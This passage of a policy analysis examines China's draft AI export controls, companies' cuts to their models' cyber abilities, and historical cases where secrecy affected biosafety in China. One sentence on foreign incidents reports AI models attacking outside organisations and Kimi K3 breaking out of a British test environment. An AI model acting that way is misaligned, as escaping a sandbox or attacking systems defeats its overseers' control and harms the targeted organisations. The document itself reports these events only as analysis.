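| A light version on a user's own device | No export control | Hardly |

Excluding API access from the controls makes sense as a safety policy, because foreign customers receive answers and the company keeps the model. The treatment of weights is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a company would face more scrutiny for delivering a model to one named customer in Singapore than for publishing it for everyone, including people it could never identify. This difference is easier to explain if the aim is to stop foreigners from buying exclusive access to Chinese technology while letting Chinese models spread. The difference also fits the government's stated policy of encouraging open source.

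The light-device exemption creates a smaller gap. Colville suggests it may cover compressed models on laptops or office servers, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the ministry has not defined it. A compressed model usually loses some ability but can still be useful, and its developer cannot monitor it.

If the ministry approves every open release automatically, the controls won't restrict the main way models spread. Officials would learn more about what companies were publishing, but an attacker could download the same files as before. The draft could even have increased the spread for a time because, as ChinaTalk notes, it gave companies a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrived. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system for running models more cheaply. DeepInfer might count as a controlled technology because it supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,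 but there is no evidence that DeepSeek brought the release forward to avoid the rules.

The automatic licence may still prove useful, because officials could slow it down or attach conditions. Colville argues that the ministries now have the power to delay or block future releases, though their present aim seems to be monitoring. No procedure yet exists for issuing automatic licences for technology. For goods, MOFCOM usually takes ten working days, according to Colville. That is two weeks, as long as Z.ai set aside in August to test GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. A regulator could use that time to require tests for dangerous abilities, but the accounts of the draft don't mention any.

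The final rules may also change under pressure from industry. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that the limits under discussion in July would have restricted both closed and open-weight models, and possibly future ones. By October, open releases qualified for the automatic licence. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* cited two Beijing lawyers, quoted by state media, who said the AI entries had changed since a first draft some months earlier and the published version reflected several of the companies' concerns. The companies had an interest in keeping open release easy.

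### No entry for biological ability

None of the AI entries Akin lists depends on whether a model can help someone make or enhance a pathogen. The draft covers pathogens only in a separate ban on exporting certain laboratory techniques. A model with dangerous biological abilities would therefore need a licence only if it met some other criterion, such as having 2 trillion parameters.

The ranking test could cover some biological models by accident, because it includes specialised abilities. Suppose a Chinese company built a model that came third in a respected international ranking for designing proteins. Officials could argue that the company needed a licence to export the model, whatever the model's size. But if the company published the weights, it would qualify for the automatic licence, and nobody would have to check what proteins the model could design.

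The data entries could also restrict models indirectly. If officials classified certain pathogen data as "important", a model trained on it might need a licence. The draft would exempt a model if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and did not substantially improve its ability to help develop core technology in the data's field. The company would also have to take security measures and prevent the model from reproducing the data. These conditions could rule out the exemption for a model trained on a small but powerful set of laboratory results. The separate exemption for lawfully public data would still cover most published virus genomes.

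The draft includes a capability-based ban for cyber attacks but not for biology, so it gives companies no legal reason to reduce a model's biological abilities before publishing it. The drafters could have written a similar ban for biology, perhaps using a test of whether a model helps novices complete laboratory tasks. They may have left it out because cyber ability is easier to measure. A tester can check within minutes whether an attack program works, while checking a pathogen protocol takes a laboratory and may be dangerous. Commerce officials may also have heard more about hacking from the companies they consulted.

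### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

Within a week, on 22 October, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and licensing for overseas use (ITHome). MiniMax confirmed this the next day for some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

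The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) described this as approval, but the duty in force was only to register. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out that the state media post did not identify the models, the destination countries or any individual authorisation documents. The post also assured AI companies that they could continue their commercial work as usual. The episode is good evidence that registration did not stop open releases in its first week, but it does not show whether officials asked either company to test or change a model first.

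### Companies cut cyber abilities

Other companies became more cautious over the next month. Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both models were less able to attack computer systems and better at defending them. Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson give no test scores for any of the three models, so the size of the reductions is uncertain.

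The draft probably contributed to the cuts in cyber ability. Companies reduced the ability that MOFCOM proposed to ban, at a time when a model with strong offensive skills might have become harder to release openly. Tencent published Hy4 less than five weeks after the announcement. It could have adjusted a finished model in that time, though it would have had very little time to remove hacking material from the original training data and retrain a large model. It could also have begun earlier. Companies had been discussing the controls with officials since at least July, so a change made before 16 October could still be a response to the coming rules.

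For the same reason, the motive for Z.ai's August review of GLM-5.3 is unclear. The review came two months before the published draft, but not before the consultations. Z.ai also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. It may have been preparing for regulation, protecting its reputation, or doing what American companies had already done with their strongest cyber models.

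Foreign incidents gave companies another reason to act. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations, and Kimi K3 broke out of a British test environment. In October CrowdStrike named DeepSeek in its account of the VAPOR PANDA attacks. A Chinese company hoping to sell to foreign banks or governments would not want its model named in the next report. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would be enough to do real harm. His quoted remarks did not mention export law.

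Alibaba's decision fits a commercial explanation better. It had already withheld a Qwen model months before the draft, and when it resumed publishing weights, it sought a share of the revenue from other companies that hosted them. As a large cloud provider, it earns money when customers have to use its own servers. The draft may have added a small incentive, since API access would need no licence. But if regulation were the main reason, it would be hard to explain why Alibaba gave up an automatic licence that DeepSeek and MiniMax were content to rely on.

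Changes in the models' biological abilities could help to separate these causes. Companies responding mainly to the text of the draft would reduce offensive cyber abilities and leave biological ones alone, while companies worried about misuse in general would probably reduce both. Ding and Anderson report only cyber cuts, which favours the draft as the explanation. But the summer's incidents also involved hacking rather than pathogens, so the cuts could be a response to either. Running BioTIER on Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and comparing the results with those of each company's previous model, would show whether the companies' caution had extended to biology.

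Comparing each company's domestic service with its published weights would also help identify why it weakened a model. An export rule gives a company reason to weaken only the version that leaves China, while concern about its reputation or about crime at home would give it reason to weaken both. If Tencent had kept the stronger cyber functions for Chinese customers, that would suggest it was responding to the export rule.

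Whatever the cause, the cuts probably make the newest models somewhat less useful to hackers. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from training was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, though no method could eliminate the risk. Attackers can keep using DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and the original Kimi K3, whose developers released the weights before the cuts. Those models will become less useful as defenders fix the flaws these models can find, but the groups using ARTEX in October were already breaking into networks with the models they had.

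## Cases in which secrecy or state control affected biological safety

China's outbreaks and laboratory accidents provide evidence of how officials use their control, though no known biological attack has tested the country's rules. Political secrecy delayed warnings in some of these cases. Holidays, rivalry between agencies and scientific mistakes also caused delays, as they do in countries with a free press.

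### SARS, 2002–2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) probably first infected someone in Foshan, Guangdong province, in mid-November 2002. It infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* describes a January 1996 rule that classed the most serious infectious diseases as "highly secret" from the first case until the official announcement. Doctors and journalists who spoke about an outbreak before the announcement risked punishment for leaking state secrets.

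On 27 January 2003, investigators sent Guangdong's health bureau a "top secret" report on the disease later named SARS. Nobody authorized to open it was available for three days. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most health workers were on holiday for Chinese New Year. Because the report was classified, Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the disease with other provinces or warn Hong Kong. Hong Kong soon had its own epidemic, and the virus spread from there to other countries. When the first patient in northern China reached a Beijing military hospital on 2 March, the doctors there knew little about the illness.

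Guangdong officials acknowledged 305 SARS cases on 11 February 2003, but the provincial propaganda bureau stopped press coverage again on 23 February, shortly before the national legislature's annual session. Beijing's city government hid the size of its outbreak from the Party leadership as well as the public. The concealment ended after Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, accused the health minister of lying and Time magazine published the story on 9 April.

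Secrecy best explains the failure to warn Hong Kong and Beijing's hospitals, because Guangdong already had information that they could have used. Other failures had more ordinary causes. The secret report did not mention signs that the disease was highly contagious, so sharing it would have helped less than its classification suggests. SARS was not on the list of diseases that local officials were legally required to report. Regulations allowed only the national disease-control centre to hold virus samples, and it had to negotiate with local centres to get them. After examining only two samples, its chief virologist wrongly announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium. Canada also struggled to control SARS, although it had no comparable news blackout.

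### H7N9 influenza samples, 2017–2018

H7N9 is a bird flu virus that kills about 40% of the people who catch it, according to *China Has Been Withholding Bird Flu Samples for a Year* (Fleishman, 2018). It has not spread easily between people, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rated its pandemic potential higher than that of any other influenza virus it had assessed (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, *One Hundred Years of Influenza Since the 1918 Pandemic*).

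Citing American health officials, Baumgaertner (*China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus*, August 2018) reported that the Chinese government had withheld H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year despite repeated requests. Poultry World (*China ‘withholding’ H7N9 virus sample*, 2018) reported that Britain had also asked for a sample and received none, with "safety considerations" given as the reason.

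Under a 2011 World Health Organization (WHO) agreement, countries are supposed to send influenza samples with pandemic potential to designated research centres "in a timely manner". Baumgaertner, in a report extracted in the University of Toledo's *China has not provided samples of the dangerous virus, H7N9* (2018), explains that this normally takes several months because of paperwork, approvals and the need for a licensed carrier. The preceding wave of infections had 766 reported cases, almost all in China, according to the same extract. The legal experts Thomas Bollyky and David Fidler, whose article appears in KFF's *International Community Should Strengthen Global Mechanism For Virus Sample Sharing*, say the agreement facilitates sharing but does not mandate it. China took much longer than usual with its H7N9 samples, but the agreement set no fixed deadline.

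The motive is still unclear. Officials may have been cautious about shipping a deadly virus, slow, or looking for leverage in the trade dispute that had begun that year. The case is weak evidence of political secrecy, because China had publicly reported the epidemic. The disagreement was over control of the physical virus, which researchers need to check how well vaccines and drugs work. Indonesia, a democracy, withheld samples of another bird flu virus, H5N1, in 2007, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The 2011 agreement was partly a response to that dispute.

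No H7N9 pandemic followed, so the delay did little visible harm. It would have mattered much more if the virus had started to spread between people while foreign laboratories were still waiting.

### The orders of January 2020

Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) and the Associated Press's *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) reconstruct the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak from interviews and documents. The Associated Press also used recordings of internal WHO meetings.

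| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | Vision Medicals, a Guangzhou company, has most of the genome and tells a Wuhan hospital by telephone that it has found a new coronavirus |
| 1 January 2020 | A provincial health official tells a sequencing company to stop testing and destroy its samples |
| 2 January | A team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology decodes the whole genome |
| 3 January | The National Health Commission forbids unauthorised publication and orders laboratories to hand over or destroy samples |
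| 5 January | Two more government laboratories, and Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai, have the genome |
| 11 January | Zhang's team publishes it on an open website |
| 12 January | Government laboratories publish their own sequences |
| 20 January | Chinese authorities confirm that the virus spreads between people |

Under the order of 3 January, laboratories that already had samples had to send them to institutions chosen by the government or destroy them "on the spot". Nobody could release information about the virus without permission. The fullest text of the order is in U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows*. The campaign group obtained the document through a lawsuit and translated it with Google Translate.

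Liu Dengfeng, an official at China's health commission, said in May 2020 that samples at unauthorised laboratories were destroyed to prevent laboratory risks and "secondary disasters" from an unidentified pathogen, according to Chinascope. Commission officials also said they wanted consistent results from four state laboratories working at the same time.

It is reasonable to move samples of an unknown virus out of ordinary commercial laboratories, where it can infect technicians, to laboratories that can handle it more safely. One virologist told Caixin that officials also ordered the Wuhan Institute of Virology to destroy its samples. If so, the safety argument is weaker, because the institute has a laboratory of the highest safety grade. The argument does not justify the ban on publication, because posting a genome exposes no technician to infection and helps other countries identify the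 virus. Scientists in Bangkok found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan, but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

Chinese data compiled later and reported by Associated Press suggest that the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January. At a constant rate, it would have grown four- to sixfold in the nine days before the genome appeared. Earlier publication would not have prevented all of that growth, because containment also required isolating patients. The delay in warning the public probably did more harm. Zhang told the health commission on 5 January that the virus was "likely infectious", but the Chinese disease-control centre had no authority to alert the public. Authorities had also punished several Wuhan doctors for "spreading rumors". A study cited in TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out* estimated that China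 would have had 66% fewer cases if its containment measures had begun one week earlier, and 86% fewer if two weeks earlier.

Sources disagree about what happened to Zhang's laboratory. The South China Morning Post reported that the laboratory was ordered to close for "rectification" on 12 January, the day after it published the genome, and was given no reason. A later Associated Press investigation, *Toxic*, dated the closure to 6 January. If that is right, the closure cannot have been a punishment for the publication on 11 January, though it could still have been an attempt to control the research. Zhang himself denied any prolonged closure and told TIME that it was normal for officials to check his laboratory's methods. He still worked in China, so he had reason to be careful about what he said.

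Zhang also said he submitted the genome to GenBank, an American public database, on 5 January, and the date in the database matches his account. GenBank can take days or weeks to process a submission, so part of the delay arose outside China. Dale Fisher, a Singaporean doctor who visited China with a WHO delegation, saw the Chinese delay as "appropriate verification" rather than malice.

The Associated Press blames both tight control of information and competition within China's health system. Beijing blames local officials for the early mistakes. Huang, in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, agrees that local leaders seem to have played a larger part than they did in the SARS epidemic. But the national health commission issued the ban on publication, so local incompetence cannot explain the ban.

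Open societies also lost time. The US government played down the danger for weeks, and in February 2020 the US CDC sent laboratories a faulty test. Those failures mainly delayed the American response, whereas the Chinese order kept information from every other country when only China had it.

### Data requested by WHO

WHO set up an advisory group of 27 experts in 2021 to study where the virus came from. In June 2025 the group reported that it still lacked much of the evidence it needed. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about research and safety conditions in the city's laboratories, but had received none of these (WHO, 2025).

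The missing data limit what other countries can learn about preventing another pandemic. The group considers an animal source best supported by the available evidence, but it cannot trace the animals back through the farms that supplied the market. It has seen no evidence of a laboratory accident beyond speculation, but it cannot rule one out without staff health records and biosafety documents. A regulator deciding whether to spend more on inspecting wildlife farms or laboratories would want both the farm and the laboratory records.

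Scientists in China did share some useful information. Some tested 43,850 stored blood samples from Wuhan donors and reported no sign of infection before December 2019. Others shared genetic data from the market, which foreign researchers used to identify raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals at stalls where swabs had tested positive. According to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), Chinese scientists also reported testing 32,479 animal samples without finding the virus, but did not explain how they had chosen the animals.

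Some gaps may have causes other than concealment. Vendors had probably removed many animals before investigators arrived to take samples. WHO notes that Chinese law prohibits the wildlife trade in such markets, which may make it harder to document and share where the animals came from.

China denies withholding information. Xi Jinping has said that it always informed WHO and the world "in a most timely fashion". In an April 2025 white paper, the government repeated that claim and called for the search for the virus's origins to shift to the United States. The Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members of the advisory group asked WHO not to list them as authors of the group's report.

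The United States and Germany also withheld some of what the group requested, including important intelligence reports, according to Health Policy Watch. China's refusal matters more to the investigation because China had the patients' records, the laboratories and the farms, while the other two governments were withholding their analysis of an outbreak abroad.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, 2018

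In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines had prohibited implanting genetically altered embryos since 2003 but carried no serious penalties. Provincial investigators reported in January 2019 that he had raised his own money, avoided supervision and used a forged ethics certificate. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

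The scandal contributed to the 2019 regulation on human genetic resources and the Biosecurity Law. A criminal ban on implanting edited embryos followed in March 2021. How much his university and others around him knew remains disputed.

According to the Chinese government, He Jiankui hid this experiment from officials as well as the public, so the state did not conceal it beforehand. Oversight failed because it relied on applicants' documents and on institutions to watch their own staff. A scientist planning a risky virus experiment could exploit the same weakness. Several American scientists knew of He's plans and did not alert the public, so foreign openness did not stop him either.

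Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment in China, which is consistent with the tougher law working. But gene-edited babies have not become common in countries that kept their old rules either, and scientists everywhere saw He Jiankui go to prison. The harm also differed from a catastrophe, because the edited genes could not spread from the children to strangers as a pathogen can.

### The Lanzhou leak, 2019

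From late July to late August 2019, a state-owned factory in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant while making an animal vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can cause long-lasting fever and joint pain. The factory's waste gas carried live bacteria over the surrounding area. Students and staff at a nearby veterinary research institute were the first people known to test positive, in November. A year later, the city's health authorities had counted more than 10,000 positive tests.

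The authorities withdrew the factory's licences to produce brucellosis vaccines in January 2020, and the company apologised and disciplined eight people. Licensing had not prevented the leak because it did not ensure that workers checked whether the disinfectant had expired. The penalties may have made other factories more careful, but no published comparison of their safety records before and after the leak shows this.

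Secrecy did not cause the leak but may have worsened its consequences. The city announced the outbreak in December 2019 but did not report thousands of cases until September 2020. Officials may have delayed the bad news, or the coronavirus epidemic may have slowed testing. Brucellosis rarely spreads between people, so the delay was less dangerous than it would have been with influenza.

Britain had a comparable failure in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle nearby. Investigators published their findings within weeks. Openness did not prevent the escape, but farmers and other laboratories learned what had gone wrong much sooner.

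### Outbreaks that state control helped to contain

The best-documented success of state control came at the end of the SARS epidemic. On 17 April 2003 the Party's top leaders ordered officials to stop covering up cases, and three days later they removed the health minister and Beijing's mayor. Every province had to report its new cases by noon the next day. Inspection teams went to 26 provinces, and by the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. Beijing had quarantined 18,000 people by 7 May, and patients received free treatment. The epidemic weakened in late May, and the last two patients left hospital in August.

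Political control probably made that campaign faster and larger. That control may not have been essential, because Canada and Singapore also contained SARS. Isolation was effective because patients mostly infected others after becoming visibly ill. The Institute of Medicine volume also describes drawbacks, including Shanghai's quarantine of healthy travellers and some local officials' adjustment of figures to please superiors. The campaign began in earnest only when the leaders demanded accurate reports, so its success is evidence for strong public-health powers but not for secrecy.

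Officials acted sooner when SARS spread from animals to people again at the end of 2003. They ordered the destruction of civets and raccoon dogs at a market in Guangdong and found the virus in 14 of 18 animals tested. They then visited civet farms that had supplied the market from 12 provinces, and all 1,107 samples tested negative. The cull may have prevented another epidemic, though the virus might also have died out on its own. By June 2025, WHO had received no comparable results for the farms that supplied Wuhan's market, even though the SARS investigation suggests that Chinese authorities knew how to do such a survey.

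China's control of H7N9 may be another success. China began vaccinating poultry against the virus nationwide in late 2017, and reported human infections fell from hundreds in one season to a handful in the next. Baumgaertner reported that the government claimed to have nearly eradicated the virus. The fall in cases makes it plausible that compulsory vaccination worked, but the government was refusing to share clinical data, so foreign scientists were less able to check whether it had.

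### Why known cases can mislead

Accidents attract investigators and journalists, but a prevented accident may leave only a rejected application in a file. Suppose a country's scientists propose 100 dangerous projects. Strict reviewers might reject 95 and see the other five cause accidents, while careless reviewers might approve all 100 and also see five cause accidents. Newspapers would report five accidents in either case, so an analyst who looked only at accidents could not tell the strict reviewers from the careless ones.

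Secrecy creates a bias in the other direction, since any concealment that nobody exposed is missing from this set of cases. Jiang's letter exposed the SARS cover-up, and leaked documents and recordings exposed much of what happened in January 2020. Secrecy also biases comparisons between countries, because a government that publishes every laboratory accident can look more dangerous than one that publishes none.

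Researchers could reduce both biases by choosing cases before looking at how they ended. For instance, they could list every new virus found in people in China since 2002 and measure the time from each virus's first identification in a laboratory to its public announcement. The list would include H7N9, whose genetic sequences Chinese scientists shared in 2013 as the government announced the first human infections. To study prevention, researchers could take a random sample of laboratories, whether or not they had ever had an accident, and compare what inspectors found before and after a rule changed.
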